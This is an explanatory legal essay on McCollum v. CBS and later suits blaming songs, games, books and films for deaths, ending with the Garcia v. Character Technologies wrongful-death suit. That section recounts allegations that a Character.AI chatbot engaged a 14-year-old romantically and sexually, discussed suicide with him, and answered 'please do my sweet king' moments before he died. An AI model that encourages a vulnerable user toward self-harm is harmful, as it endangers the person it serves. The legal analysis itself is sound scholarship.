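# McCollum v. CBS (1988) and liability for suicides linked to chatbots

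## What did the court decide in McCollum v. CBS, and why?

*McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* is a 1988 decision of the California Court of Appeal on whether a musician and his record company can owe damages for a listener's suicide. The family of John McCollum, who killed himself at 19, sued the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne, CBS Records and several others involved in writing and publishing the songs. The court ruled for the defendants before any trial. It held that the suit was barred by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops the government from punishing protected speech. The amendment applies to suits between private parties because a court that awards damages is part of the government. The court also held that, even without the First Amendment, the family had no claim under ordinary California injury law.

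Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people converse with AI characters, cited the litigation over Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" when it asked a federal judge to dismiss a wrongful-death suit, Courthouse News Service reported. "The medium makes no difference," the company's lawyer wrote. The California judges in McCollum, however, discussed the medium at length, which in that case was a record made years earlier and sold to anyone who wanted it.

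### The facts as the family pleaded them

In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc*, Justice Croskey (1988) set out the family's account for a unanimous three-judge panel. John McCollum had a drinking problem and serious emotional problems. On the night of October 26, 1984, he played one side of the album *Blizzard of Oz* and one side of *Diary of a Madman* over and over on the living room stereo. He later went to his bedroom, put on headphones and died while listening to the last side of a third album, *Speak of the Devil*.

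John McCollum had listened to "Suicide Solution" earlier, in the living room, along with other songs. His family admitted that it was not playing when he died, but popular accounts often get this wrong. *Osbourne Denounces Suit in Teen-Ager's Suicide* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1986) describes him as listening to the song when he died, and *An Ozzy Osbourne fan dies by suicide* (HISTORY.com, 2009) describes him as playing the album that contains it.

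Besides the printed lyrics, the family's case relied on Osbourne's image and his relationship with his fans. They alleged that he had become a cult figure, that he and CBS cultivated this image for profit, and that both knew his audience included many troubled adolescents and young adults. Osbourne often sang in the first person and addressed the listener as "you", so fans could feel he was talking directly to them. The family argued from all this that he had a "special relationship" of kinship with his fans. In law, a special relationship is one that creates a duty to protect another person, which strangers do not normally have.

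The family also alleged that a 28-second instrumental break in "Suicide Solution" contained "masked" lyrics urging the listener to get a gun and use it. They said these lyrics were sung at one and a half times normal speed and were missing from the album cover. They described the words as "not immediately intelligible" but said someone who concentrated could make them out. Finally, they alleged that at least one recording used sound tones that affected the listener's mental state.

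### From complaint to dismissal

The family filed suit on October 25, 1985, and amended the complaint in December, claiming negligence, product liability and intentional misconduct. Their lawyer, Thomas Anderson, announced the suit to the press the following January. Osbourne held his own press conference, where his lawyer, Howard Weitzman, described "Suicide Solution" as an anti-suicide song about a friend who drank himself to death.

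The defendants filed a demurrer, which most American courts call a motion to dismiss. It argues that the allegations, even if true, give no right to damages, and asks the judge to end the suit at the start. Judge John L. Cole of the Los Angeles Superior Court agreed on August 7, 1986, because he considered the First Amendment an absolute bar, but he gave the family 60 days to ask for permission to try again. Anderson then raised the masked lyrics, which he said an equalizer and computer analysis had brought out, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Suit Alleges 'Hidden' Osbourne Suicide Lyrics*. Osbourne's lawyers denied that any hidden lyrics existed, and CBS denied placing any intentional hum in its records.

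Cole refused permission on December 19 and dismissed the case. He said the suit "reads more like a novel than a legal pleading", the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Suit Claiming Ozzy Osbourne Song Led to Suicide Dismissed*. At that hearing, CBS's lawyers compared the song to Hamlet's soliloquy and the death of Anna Karenina. One of them, William Vaughn, conceded that John McCollum may have been "particularly susceptible" and asked whether every writer must therefore write for the most easily disturbed reader.

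The Court of Appeal affirmed on July 12, 1988, and denied a rehearing on July 27. On October 12 the California Supreme Court declined to review the case. Declining review is not an endorsement, so the ruling remains that of an intermediate court. California trial courts must follow it on both the First Amendment and state injury law. Courts outside the California system, including federal courts, may follow its reading of the First Amendment if they find it persuasive, but they are not bound by it.

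Because the case ended on a demurrer, the appeal court assumed that the family's last draft complaint was true and treated it as their case "in its strongest light". No judge or jury ever found that the masked lyrics existed or that the music had anything to do with the death.

### Why the song was not incitement

Croskey began by stating that the First Amendment protects music along with plays, pictures and books. He wrote that it also protects the audience, since the public has its own interest in receiving expression, which lawyers call listeners' rights. He then listed the kinds of speech it does not protect: obscenity; libel, false advertising, solicitation of crime and the like; speech that is an integral part of a crime; and incitement, the only exception the family relied on.

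The test for incitement comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets government punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is both directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court found no incitement when a man at an antiwar demonstration shouted that the crowd would take the street "again (or later)", because his words pointed to no definite time. For Osbourne's case, Croskey restated the test to require that the music be "directed and intended" toward the imminent suicide of listeners and likely to bring it about. The death had to be "a specifically intended consequence", not just the result of an unreasonable reaction to the music.

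Croskey found neither an intent to bring about listeners' imminent suicide nor a likelihood of that result. None of the lyrics ordered anyone to take any concrete action at a particular time, let alone immediately. At most they expressed the view that suicide is an acceptable way out of an unendurable life, an idea with "a long intellectual tradition" that the defendants were free to advocate. He added that the words of "Suicide Solution" could just as easily carry the opposite meaning. A commentator in the *Los Angeles Times* (1990) later explained that "solution" refers to liquor as well as an answer to a problem. The court could not choose this opposite reading over the family's on a demurrer, and Croskey said he was not relying on it. He raised it to show what happens when litigants "cast judges in the role of censor".

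His last and broadest reason was that lyrics and poetry cannot contain a call to action, because no rational person takes them literally.

This part of the opinion is less convincing than the rest. The masked words, as alleged, were in the imperative, and they are the only words in the case that look like a command. Croskey set them aside in a subordinate clause as "unintelligible" and not playing at the time. The point about timing is strong, because it is hard to find a command to act immediately in a song that had finished before the listener changed rooms. The rule about rational listeners is weaker, because the family's whole complaint was that the defendants knowingly sold to people who might not respond as rational listeners do. That rule also concerns how courts interpret songs, and it would not obviously apply to plain prose addressed to someone who has asked a question.

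The family also argued that a jury should decide what counts as incitement. They cited the first of two appeal rulings in *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.*, a suit by a girl whose attackers had seen a similar assault in a television film. The appeal court sent that case back in 1977 because the trial judge had watched the film and made findings of fact himself, although the plaintiff had asked for a jury. Croskey treated that ruling as purely procedural. In McCollum's case the family had already pleaded everything they would try to prove, so whether those facts amounted to incitement was a question of law.

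### Why damages count as a restraint

California courts had already rejected the distinction between banning speech and awarding damages for it. The family wanted compensation rather than a ban on the records, and might have argued that this left Osbourne free to sing what he liked. When the television case returned on appeal, Christian (1981), in *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co*, held that a negligence claim over a broadcast fails without incitement, because networks afraid of damages would censor themselves. He drew on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the US Supreme Court said that fear of damages can inhibit speakers more than fear of prosecution.

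Croskey adopted the argument, in places nearly word for word, and applied it to composers, performers and record companies. He reasoned that damages for protected speech would be "just as violative of the First Amendment as a prior restraint", meaning a ban imposed in advance. Fear of such damages would lead future songwriters to censor themselves, whether or not the family deserved sympathy.

### Why the defendants owed no duty of care

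The court could have stopped there. It went on to hold that the family's claims failed even with the First Amendment set aside, starting with negligence. A negligence claim needs a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to avoid careless harm to the person injured. California judges decide whether one exists by weighing factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968):

- how foreseeable the harm was
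- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
- how close the connection is between the conduct and the injury
- how much moral blame attaches to the conduct
- the policy of preventing future harm
- the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community of imposing a duty
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance

The degree of foreseeability needed to establish a duty is "elastic". A modest degree can support a duty when a precaution is easy to take or the policy reasons for preventing the harm are strong, but more is needed when prevention is burdensome. Croskey reasoned that the only way to prevent this kind of harm was to restrain or punish art, which would place a great burden on society. The family therefore had to show "a very high degree of foreseeability", and they had not come close. He held that a suicide was not a reasonably foreseeable consequence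 of the defendants' "remote artistic activities". Foreseeability is ordinarily a question for a jury, but he decided it himself because he saw no room for reasonable disagreement.

The other factors the court discussed also weighed against liability. The connection was not close, because the recording was made years before the death. The defendants were not morally to blame, since they had neither intended the death nor had reason to anticipate it. "Perhaps most significantly", the court wrote, a free society could not ask artists to limit their work for fear of its effect on emotionally troubled people.

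The negligence ruling thus depends on the First Amendment more than the court's phrase "First Amendment bar aside" suggests. The court required very high foreseeability because of the value of the speech that a duty would suppress. The same sliding scale would require less foreseeability if a defendant could prevent the harm with a simple step that restricted little speech.

### The radio contest that did create liability

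The family's best authority was a case in which a broadcaster was held liable for a death that its broadcasts had led to. In July 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ, which had 48 percent of the local teenage audience, sent a disc jockey known as The Real Don Steele around the city in a conspicuous red car. The station announced where he was heading, and the first listener to reach him and meet some condition won cash. Two teenagers, aged 17 and 19, who had missed the prize at one stop, each followed Steele's car toward the next at up to 80 miles an hour. On the way they heard the station announce that he was bound for Thousand Oaks with money to give away. One of them forced another motorist off the road, killing him. A jury awarded $300,000 against the station and one of the drivers.

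Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc*, Mosk (1975) upheld the verdict. He wrote that it was foreseeable that young listeners would race, and Steele had testified that he noticed cars following him from stop to stop. The station was liable even though nobody had been hurt before and a third party had done the reckless driving. The family did not need a special relationship with the station, because that requirement applies to defendants who merely fail to help, and KHJ had created the danger. Mosk briefly rejected the free-speech defence, writing that the First Amendment does not permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

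The Court of Appeal could not overrule the California Supreme Court's decision in *Weirum*, but it could read it narrowly. Christian had done so in 1981, confining it to broadcasters who urge listeners "to act in an inherently dangerous manner". Croskey adopted that reading and also distinguished Osbourne's music from the broadcasts in *Weirum*. Osbourne had recorded it years before, with no "real time" urging and "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners".

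The law professor Eugene Volokh, who filed a brief for free-speech groups in a later suit against Netflix, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Netflix Wins Lawsuit Over 13 Reasons Why, on Statute of Limitations Grounds* that the First Amendment compelled California courts to limit *Weirum* in this way. He may be right, but Croskey's account of *Weirum* does not quite fit the case. Croskey suggested that the contest could be viewed as a kind of incitement to imminent lawless conduct. Mosk, however, asked whether the station had created an unreasonable risk. He never mentioned *Brandenburg* or asked what the station intended. Croskey seems to have noticed the difficulty, since he added that the contest shared with incitement a very high foreseeability of harm, and that "[u]nder such circumstances, imposition of negligence liability does not offend the First Amendment." On its face, that sentence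 allows liability for words without proof that the speaker wanted anyone hurt. Yet Croskey's conclusion again described incitement as the dividing line, and he did not reconcile the two passages.

### Intent and the crime of aiding suicide

Two of the family's four counts alleged intentional wrongdoing. Croskey held that both failed because the family plainly could not allege that the defendants released the music in order to cause John's suicide or another listener's. It was not enough that the defendants meant to release the records and, as the family alleged, knew some listeners might harm themselves.

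One of these counts invoked section 401 of the California Penal Code. Under the older wording (*CA Penal Code § 401*, 2016), anyone who "deliberately aids, or advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" was guilty of a felony. The current text (*CA Penal Code § 401*, 2024) keeps the offence but exempts people who comply with the state's End of Life Option Act.

The wording of section 401 supported the family's argument, since people advise and encourage with words. But the California Supreme Court had already read the statute narrowly in *In re Joseph G.* (1983), requiring some participation in the events leading up to the death, such as supplying the means. Croskey concluded from this that a defendant must have specifically intended John's suicide and participated directly in bringing it about. Distributing a record to the general public met neither requirement. The narrow reading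 has lasted. A report by the Connecticut General Assembly (2020) quotes a 2015 California appeal ruling that courts have required "something more than mere verbal solicitation". Because the *McCollum* court found no violation, it did not need to decide whether a family can sue for damages under section 401 at all.

### The product claim that dropped out

Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, whether the defect is in the design or a missing warning. The family originally pleaded this theory, but the four counts before the appeal court alleged only negligence and intentional wrongdoing. Croskey mentioned product liability once, in the procedural history, and did not analyse it. He also did not have before him what lawyers in later suits call a design claim, a claim that the harm came from the way the defendant built something rather than from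 the ideas it conveyed. The allegation about sound tones was the closest to one. It might have raised the question of whether a tone engineered to affect a listener's mental state is expression at all, but the court decided the case on the music and lyrics.

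## Did later courts follow the ruling, and when did words still lead to liability?

Courts elsewhere kept reaching the same result as *McCollum* over the next decade, though several did so without relying on it. *Catchin' the Heat of the Beat* (Firester and Jones, 2000) reviewed suits that blamed entertainment for violence or suicide and found that only the plaintiffs in *Weirum*, the radio contest case, had succeeded on anything like an incitement theory. Words have led to liability in a few other cases, where the speaker meant to help with a crime or was dealing directly with the person who died.

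### A song, a game and a rap album

Thomas and Myra Waller also blamed "Suicide Solution" for the death of their son, Michael, in May 1986, and sued Osbourne and CBS in a federal court in Georgia. Their case got further than the McCollums' did. It reached summary judgment, when a judge reviews both sides' evidence to see whether it leaves anything for a jury to decide.

Fitzpatrick (1991) ruled for the defendants in *Waller v. Osbourne*. He found no evidence that Osbourne had directed the song at any particular person or group, that Osbourne intended it to cause suicides, or that it was likely to cause them imminently. The Wallers had not alleged that their son died immediately after listening to it. Fitzpatrick thought there was a strong argument that presenting suicide to teenagers as anything but a tragedy was irresponsible and callous. But he distinguished a song that treats suicide as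 a philosophical question from words that urge a particular person to go through with it, and only the second could be incitement. The claims for negligence, nuisance, fraud and invasion of privacy also failed because the First Amendment protected the song.

Fitzpatrick mentioned *McCollum* only to identify an expert witness who had worked on both cases. He took the incitement test directly from *Brandenburg* and *Hess*. He also set *Weirum* aside more quickly than Croskey had, reasoning that the California Supreme Court never found that the radio broadcasts were fully protected speech. The distinction is weak, since the station had raised a free-speech defence and lost.

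The Eleventh Circuit's appeal ruling in *Waller v. Osbourne* (1992) consists of one word, "affirmed". In October 1992 the US Supreme Court refused without comment to revive the Wallers' suit or a second Georgia family's suit over the same song, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *POP/ROCK* (1992).

In a Kentucky case, Sheila Watters sued TSR, the publisher of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, after her son Johnny Burnett killed himself in 1987. She alleged that the game had taken over his mind and that TSR was careless in selling it to "mentally fragile" people without a warning. Chief Judge Johnstone of the federal trial court ruled for TSR in 1989 on First Amendment grounds. He reasoned that incitement and similar speech are unprotected because the harm comes too quickly for anyone to answer with more speech. Watters herself said her son was injured after five years of play,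 which left plenty of time for an answer.

On appeal, Nelson (1990) upheld the result in *Watters v. TSR, Inc* but saw no need to decide the constitutional question, because the claim failed under Kentucky negligence law. He reasoned that the only sure way to keep the game from fragile players would be to stop selling it, and he was confident that Kentucky courts would not call merely selling a parlour game careless. He also rejected the argument that TSR should have given a warning. Johnny's mother had not foreseen his suicide, so Nelson saw no reason to suppose that TSR could have, and she offered no specific evidence that the game was dangerous or that TSR knew of any danger.

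Nelson added that a suicide normally breaks the legal chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. He listed exceptions, including cases where a jailer or other custodian fails to guard someone known to be suicidal, and cases where the person is too delirious or insane to understand the act or resist the impulse. Watters had no evidence for either. Nelson's ruling therefore depends on what TSR knew and on its relationship with the player, whereas Johnstone's would have protected the game's content regardless.

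In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a federal court in Texas also gave judgment for the defendants, this time over a killing. In April 1992 Ronald Howard, who was driving a stolen car and listening to anti-police rap, shot the Texas state trooper Bill Davidson during a traffic stop. At his sentencing Howard blamed the music, particularly Tupac Shakur's album *2Pacalypse Now*, but the jury sentenced him to death. Davidson's widow sued Shakur and the record companies for gross negligence. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Rap Music and the First Amendment*, her family's lawyers argued that the album was incitement under *Brandenburg*. The court rejected that argument and also found that the defendants owed no duty of care, because they could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting. The album had sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and the family could not link it to any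 other killing.

### Hidden messages and the Judas Priest trial

One suit overcame a First Amendment defense and went to trial. In December 1985 two young men in Nevada, Raymond Belknap and James Vance, shot themselves after listening to the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Belknap died at once and Vance three years later. Their families sued the band and CBS Records, at first over the lyrics. That claim seemed bound to fail after the California ruling for Osbourne, according to The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020), a republished report from 1990. The families' lawyers then alleged that a song on the 1978 album *Stained Class* repeated the subliminal command "Do It".

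Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled before trial in *Vance v. Judas Priest* that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages. The psychologist Timothy Moore, who testified for the defence, set out the judge's reasons in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 1996. The judge reasoned that people cannot argue with a message they do not know they have received, so it adds nothing to debate, the search for truth or personal autonomy. He also reasoned that listeners have a right to be free of speech they do not want, and they cannot avoid a message they cannot detect.

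Moore explains that this theory required the families to concede that both young men were already suicidal and to argue that the command triggered an existing disposition. "Do It" means nothing unless the listener already has something in mind to do, and the families could not use the audible lyrics to supply that meaning because the lyrics were protected.

Whitehead decided the case himself in August 1990 and found for the band and CBS. He accepted that the sounds were on the record and that an ordinary listener would not consciously notice them, but he concluded that they were an accident, caused by a guitar chord coinciding with the singer's breathing out. He also found that the research presented at trial did not show that subliminal stimuli could lead to conduct of this magnitude, and that other factors explained what the two men did. Moore objects that the judge was too quick to call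 the sounds subliminal, since a sound too faint to notice may have no effect on the brain. Moore was not neutral in the case, but nobody at the trial had tested whether listeners registered the sounds unconsciously.

The Wallers had likewise first alleged that "Suicide Solution" contained audible words urging the listener to use a gun, then amended their complaint to call the same words subliminal. Fitzpatrick let them examine the master tapes, which they had told him was the only way to be certain. Their main expert reported that the words were audible but hard to make out, and therefore not subliminal. A second expert called them subliminal, but she had identified them by slowing the music down and listening, which Fitzpatrick compared to spotting objects in clouds. He did agree with Whitehead on the law, writing that a real subliminal message would deserve "little, if any" protection because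 its secrecy makes it resemble false advertising.

The exception for hidden messages has weak legal support, consisting of a Nevada trial judge's ruling and a Georgia judge's remarks about a message he found did not exist. The reasoning is more interesting than the authority, because it makes protection depend on whether the audience has a chance to weigh what it hears and reject it.

*Vance* also offers some evidence about Croskey's prediction that lawsuits would make artists censor themselves. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990) reported that CBS spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the case, which it won. Mike Greene, who headed the organisation behind the Grammy awards, said that record companies were setting up panels to review lyrics and that artists would now think twice. But CBS's litigation counsel, Gail Edwin, denied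 that the suit would have any chilling effect on the company. It is hard to tell how much of the caution came from the suit, since record sellers and performers were facing obscenity prosecutions at the same time.

### Why courts said that ideas are not products

Product liability appealed to families because, if a song or book counts as a "product," they do not have to prove that its maker was negligent. The leading ruling on whether it counts came three years after *McCollum*, in a case about two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants.

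The plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. Judge Sneed, writing for a federal appeals court applying California law, held that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. He feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. He also declined to make an exception for instruction manuals, because he saw no workable line between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live a good life.

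The plaintiffs' best argument was that several courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a chart or compass. A manufacturer can be liable if its faulty compass leads someone over a cliff, just as it can if the compass explodes in someone's hand. Sneed suggested that computer software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also belong with charts and compasses. The remark is not binding because he did not need to decide that point, but it shows that he was not excluding everything that conveys information from product liability.

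The negligence claim also failed. Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes unless it takes on that duty. He contrasted the publisher with the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which a California court had held liable for a defective product that the magazine had examined and given its seal.

*James v. Meow Media* (2002) brought the two lines of cases together. Families of students killed in a 1997 school shooting in Kentucky sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old gunman had used. According to LexPlug's *James v. Meow Media, Inc*, the court rejected the negligence claim because the violence was not legally foreseeable, and the product liability claim because ideas and images are not products. Judge Boggs acknowledged that a video cassette would be a product if it exploded and injured someone, but the families were complaining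 about what the cassettes and games communicated.

### A publisher that conceded its intent

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows how much liability can depend on intent. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland, using a manual for hired killers that Paladin had published. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and commit murders and had assisted this killer.

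The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg*, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case towards trial. It held that *Brandenburg* protects people who advocate crime in the abstract, but not detailed instructions given with the purpose of helping someone commit one. Paladin could be liable even if the killer did not act immediately after reading the book. The judges also thought a jury could infer Paladin's intent from the book and its marketing, even without the concession.

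The judges limited their ruling, writing that the First Amendment might still bar liability where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. They did not expect the decision to expose the makers of news reports or films to liability for crimes that viewers copy, since nobody could normally infer that the makers wanted the crime to happen. The US Supreme Court declined review in 1998. Paladin settled the following year and agreed to stop selling the book, so no jury decided the case.

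In *Byers v. Edmondson* (1998), a Louisiana appeals court allowed a shooting victim to sue the makers of the film *Natural Born Killers* because she alleged that they had intended viewers to imitate it. She could not produce evidence of that intent, and the makers eventually won. A plaintiff who alleges intent can therefore avoid early dismissal and put the defendant to some expense, but must still prove the allegation.

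### Two prosecutions over words to one person

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the Massachusetts courts convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. Michelle Carter was 17 and Conrad Roy was 18 when he died in 2014. She had urged him on by text message for days. The trial judge based the conviction on her conduct after Roy broke off his attempt, when she told him by phone to go back and then did nothing to get him help. The call was not recorded, and the judge relied on a message Carter later sent to a friend.

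Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Carter with causing a death by wanton or reckless conduct. They did not have to prove that her purpose was to cause the death. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, holding that the First Amendment does not protect words that are themselves the means of committing manslaughter. It distinguished Carter's pressure on a vulnerable person from general discussion of suicide and from support for an adult who has decided to end his life because of a terminal illness. The US Supreme Court declined review in 2020.

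The Minnesota Supreme Court was more protective of speech in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), though the facts were in some ways worse. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman, sought out people in despair and urged them to kill themselves. A man in England and a student in Canada did. Minnesota made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The court struck out "advise" and "encourage" because those words could cover people who only expressed a view about suicide or offered comfort. It kept "assist", which it read to cover giving someone what they need to carry out the act, including instructions. A trial judge then convicted him of assisting one suicide and attempting to assist the other, and an appeals court upheld only the conviction for assisting.

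The Minnesota judges also refused to treat the encouragement as incitement, because *Brandenburg* concerns "lawless" action and suicide is no longer a crime in Minnesota. In *McCollum*, Croskey had substituted suicide for lawless action without addressing this difficulty. On the Minnesota reading, a family could not use the incitement exception, however direct and immediate the encouragement was. Massachusetts avoided the problem by treating manslaughter as the relevant crime, since it is a crime whether or not suicide is.

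### Intent, audience, timing and practical help

Putting the cases side by side shows that no one feature explains every result.

| Case | Speaker's state of mind | Audience | Timing | Practical help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *McCollum* and *Waller* (civil) | No intent to cause suicide | General public | Recorded years earlier | None | Claims barred |
| *Weirum* (civil) | Careless | Radio listeners in a live contest | Immediate | Updates on where to drive | Damages |
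| *Rice* (civil) | Conceded intent to assist murder | Buyers of a book | Not immediate | Detailed instructions | Suit allowed, then settled |
| *Carter* (criminal) | Reckless | One known person | Immediate | Not the basis of the conviction | Conviction upheld |
| *Melchert-Dinkel* (criminal) | Intentional | Known individuals | Conversations before the deaths | Required | Only assistance punishable |

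Intent mattered most where the speaker was remote from the harm. In *Rice*, Paladin did not know the killer and sold its book by mail, so without an intent to assist, its position would have been much like that of the publisher in *Winter*. Carelessness or recklessness was enough where the speaker was directing events as they happened, as in *Weirum* and *Carter*. The courts in both cases also stressed that the defendant had created the danger. Practical help mattered in *Rice* and was decisive in *Melchert-Dinkel*, because instructions, unlike an opinion about suicide, add to a person's ability to act.

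Firester and Jones drew a similar list of factors from the entertainment cases: how specific the words were, whether they were a command or only a description, how soon the act followed, and whether something else intervened. Their list leaves out whether the speaker knew the listener, which hardly came up in suits over records and films. This was central in *Carter*, where Carter knew that Roy was afraid and had stopped his suicide attempt.

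*Carter* and *Melchert-Dinkel* are criminal cases, so they are of limited use to a family suing for damages. Prosecutors had to prove a defined offence beyond reasonable doubt against a person who chose the words. A civil plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, but a negligence suit also requires a duty of care, which neither prosecution required in that form. Roy's mother sued Carter for damages, but the suit ended in 2019 without a ruling on whether Carter owed them. The two decisions' constitutional rulings carry over more easily because the First Amendment restricts damages as well as punishment, though courts outside Massachusetts and Minnesota may treat them only as persuasive precedent.

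## How has the ruling been used in suits over chatbots?

Character Technologies relied on the Osbourne litigation in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The federal judge let most of the case go ahead and did not mention Osbourne. *McCollum* carries more weight in San Francisco, where families are suing OpenAI in state courts that must follow it.

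### The allegations in Garcia

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died on February 28, 2024, according to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025). The court's main order misprints the year as 2025. Garcia sued in October 2024. In her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she described herself as the first person in the country to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide.

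According to her complaint, Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mainly with chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He was allegedly addicted within a few months. He withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause.

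His parents took his phone away on February 23. Five days later he found it and wrote to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to do so "as soon as possible". When he asked what would happen if he came right now, it answered "please do my sweet king". He fatally injured himself moments later and died within about an hour. These messages do not mention suicide, so a jury might have had to decide what "home" meant. Garcia also alleged that characters had discussed suicide with him earlier.

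Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model. Google had refused to release that model to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. In August 2024 it rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character Technologies. Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

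### What Character Technologies took from the Osbourne suits

Before the company responded to the suit, the media-law scholar Clay Calvert wrote *An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death* for the American Enterprise Institute. He expected the company to invoke the First Amendment in its defence and named *McCollum* as a precedent. The company filed its motion to dismiss on January 24, 2025.

The motion made three main arguments, which Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, sets out:

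- the First Amendment bars damages for expressive content unless it falls into an unprotected category such as incitement or obscenity
- a ruling for Garcia would violate the right of Character.AI's users to receive speech
- product liability law does not cover a service or the ideas it conveys

The lawyers used the Osbourne and Dungeons & Dragons suits to support the first argument. WORLD's *Tragic case asks whether First Amendment covers AI* reports that they cited negligence claims that parents brought against Osbourne in 1988. The McCollums had sued in 1985, so the motion may have relied on *Waller* instead of *McCollum*, or on both. The lawyers used the older cases as examples of a general rule, writing that courts had "consistently" applied the First Amendment to dismiss such claims "on the pleadings", meaning before either side produced evidence.

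*McCollum* fits that description well, since it ended on a demurrer, but the Dungeons & Dragons case does not. TSR won that case at summary judgment, as Osbourne did in *Waller*, and the appeals court relied on negligence law instead of the First Amendment. The motion's rule was therefore more accurate about who wins these cases than about how early they end, and timing mattered a great deal in *Garcia*.

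*McCollum* also did not support the company's third argument. The McCollums had dropped their product liability claim by the time of the appeal, although ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes the case as a product liability suit.

The second argument departed from *McCollum* less obviously, by relying only on the rights of Character Technologies' users. Croskey had mentioned listeners' rights, but he was also protecting a songwriter's expression. In its reply brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company argued that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source". Calvert saw an advantage in this approach because the judge would not have to decide whether the chatbot or its makers were speaking.

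### Garcia's answer

In her March 21 response, reported in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia disputed the assumption that made the Osbourne cases relevant, which was that the defendant had communicated something. She called the chatbot's outputs "probabilistic computations" and said that listeners' rights depend on a human speaker, a role that nobody in the case claimed.

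She added that even if the outputs were speech, they would be unprotected because they were obscene and furthered harmful conduct. Finally, she argued that design measures such as checking users' ages or filtering obscene material would not change any permissible speech. She said the issue was that the defendants had designed a system that they knew, or should have known, would encourage her son to kill himself, and "not simply" that a chatbot had done so.

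TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief supporting her. It argued, among other things, that the First Amendment question depended on facts that a court could not settle on a motion to dismiss.

### Listeners' rights and the question of speech

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida heard argument in April and ruled in May (*Order*, 2025). She began her First Amendment analysis by asking whether Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. People normally cannot assert someone else's rights in court, but the US Supreme Court has made exceptions, such as letting a beer vendor challenge a law that discriminated against young male customers. Conway thought the company was in a similar position, since Garcia wanted to restrict what it could distribute to its users. She also noted that the chatbot is not a person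 and has no constitutional rights of its own.

At this point Conway cited two of the older media cases. *Davidson* was the suit over Tupac Shakur's album. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television violence had led a boy to commit violence himself. She used both cases only to show that the public has a right of access to ideas, and did not discuss their main holdings, which were that the defendants were not liable.

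The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and it failed, at least for the time being. It had compared Character.AI to video games, where players talk to scripted characters, and to social media. Conway replied that the decision depended on how a chatbot resembles those media, not on whether it does. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. It protected social media companies' choices about which posts to carry because selecting and arranging material can be expressive. A large language model (LLM) generates a chatbot's text, and the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

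Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which distinguished two ways of moderating a social media site. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out the company's expressive choice. If the company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines what is hateful, it is less clear that any human has made such a choice. Conway found Character.AI's output closer to the second example, so she declined to treat it as speech that early in the case.

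This is a weak basis for such an important step. Barrett was writing only for herself, about removing other people's posts, and she asked the question without answering it. Conway reasonably demanded an explanation, but Character.AI also offers the features she listed for video games, such as characters and dialogue.

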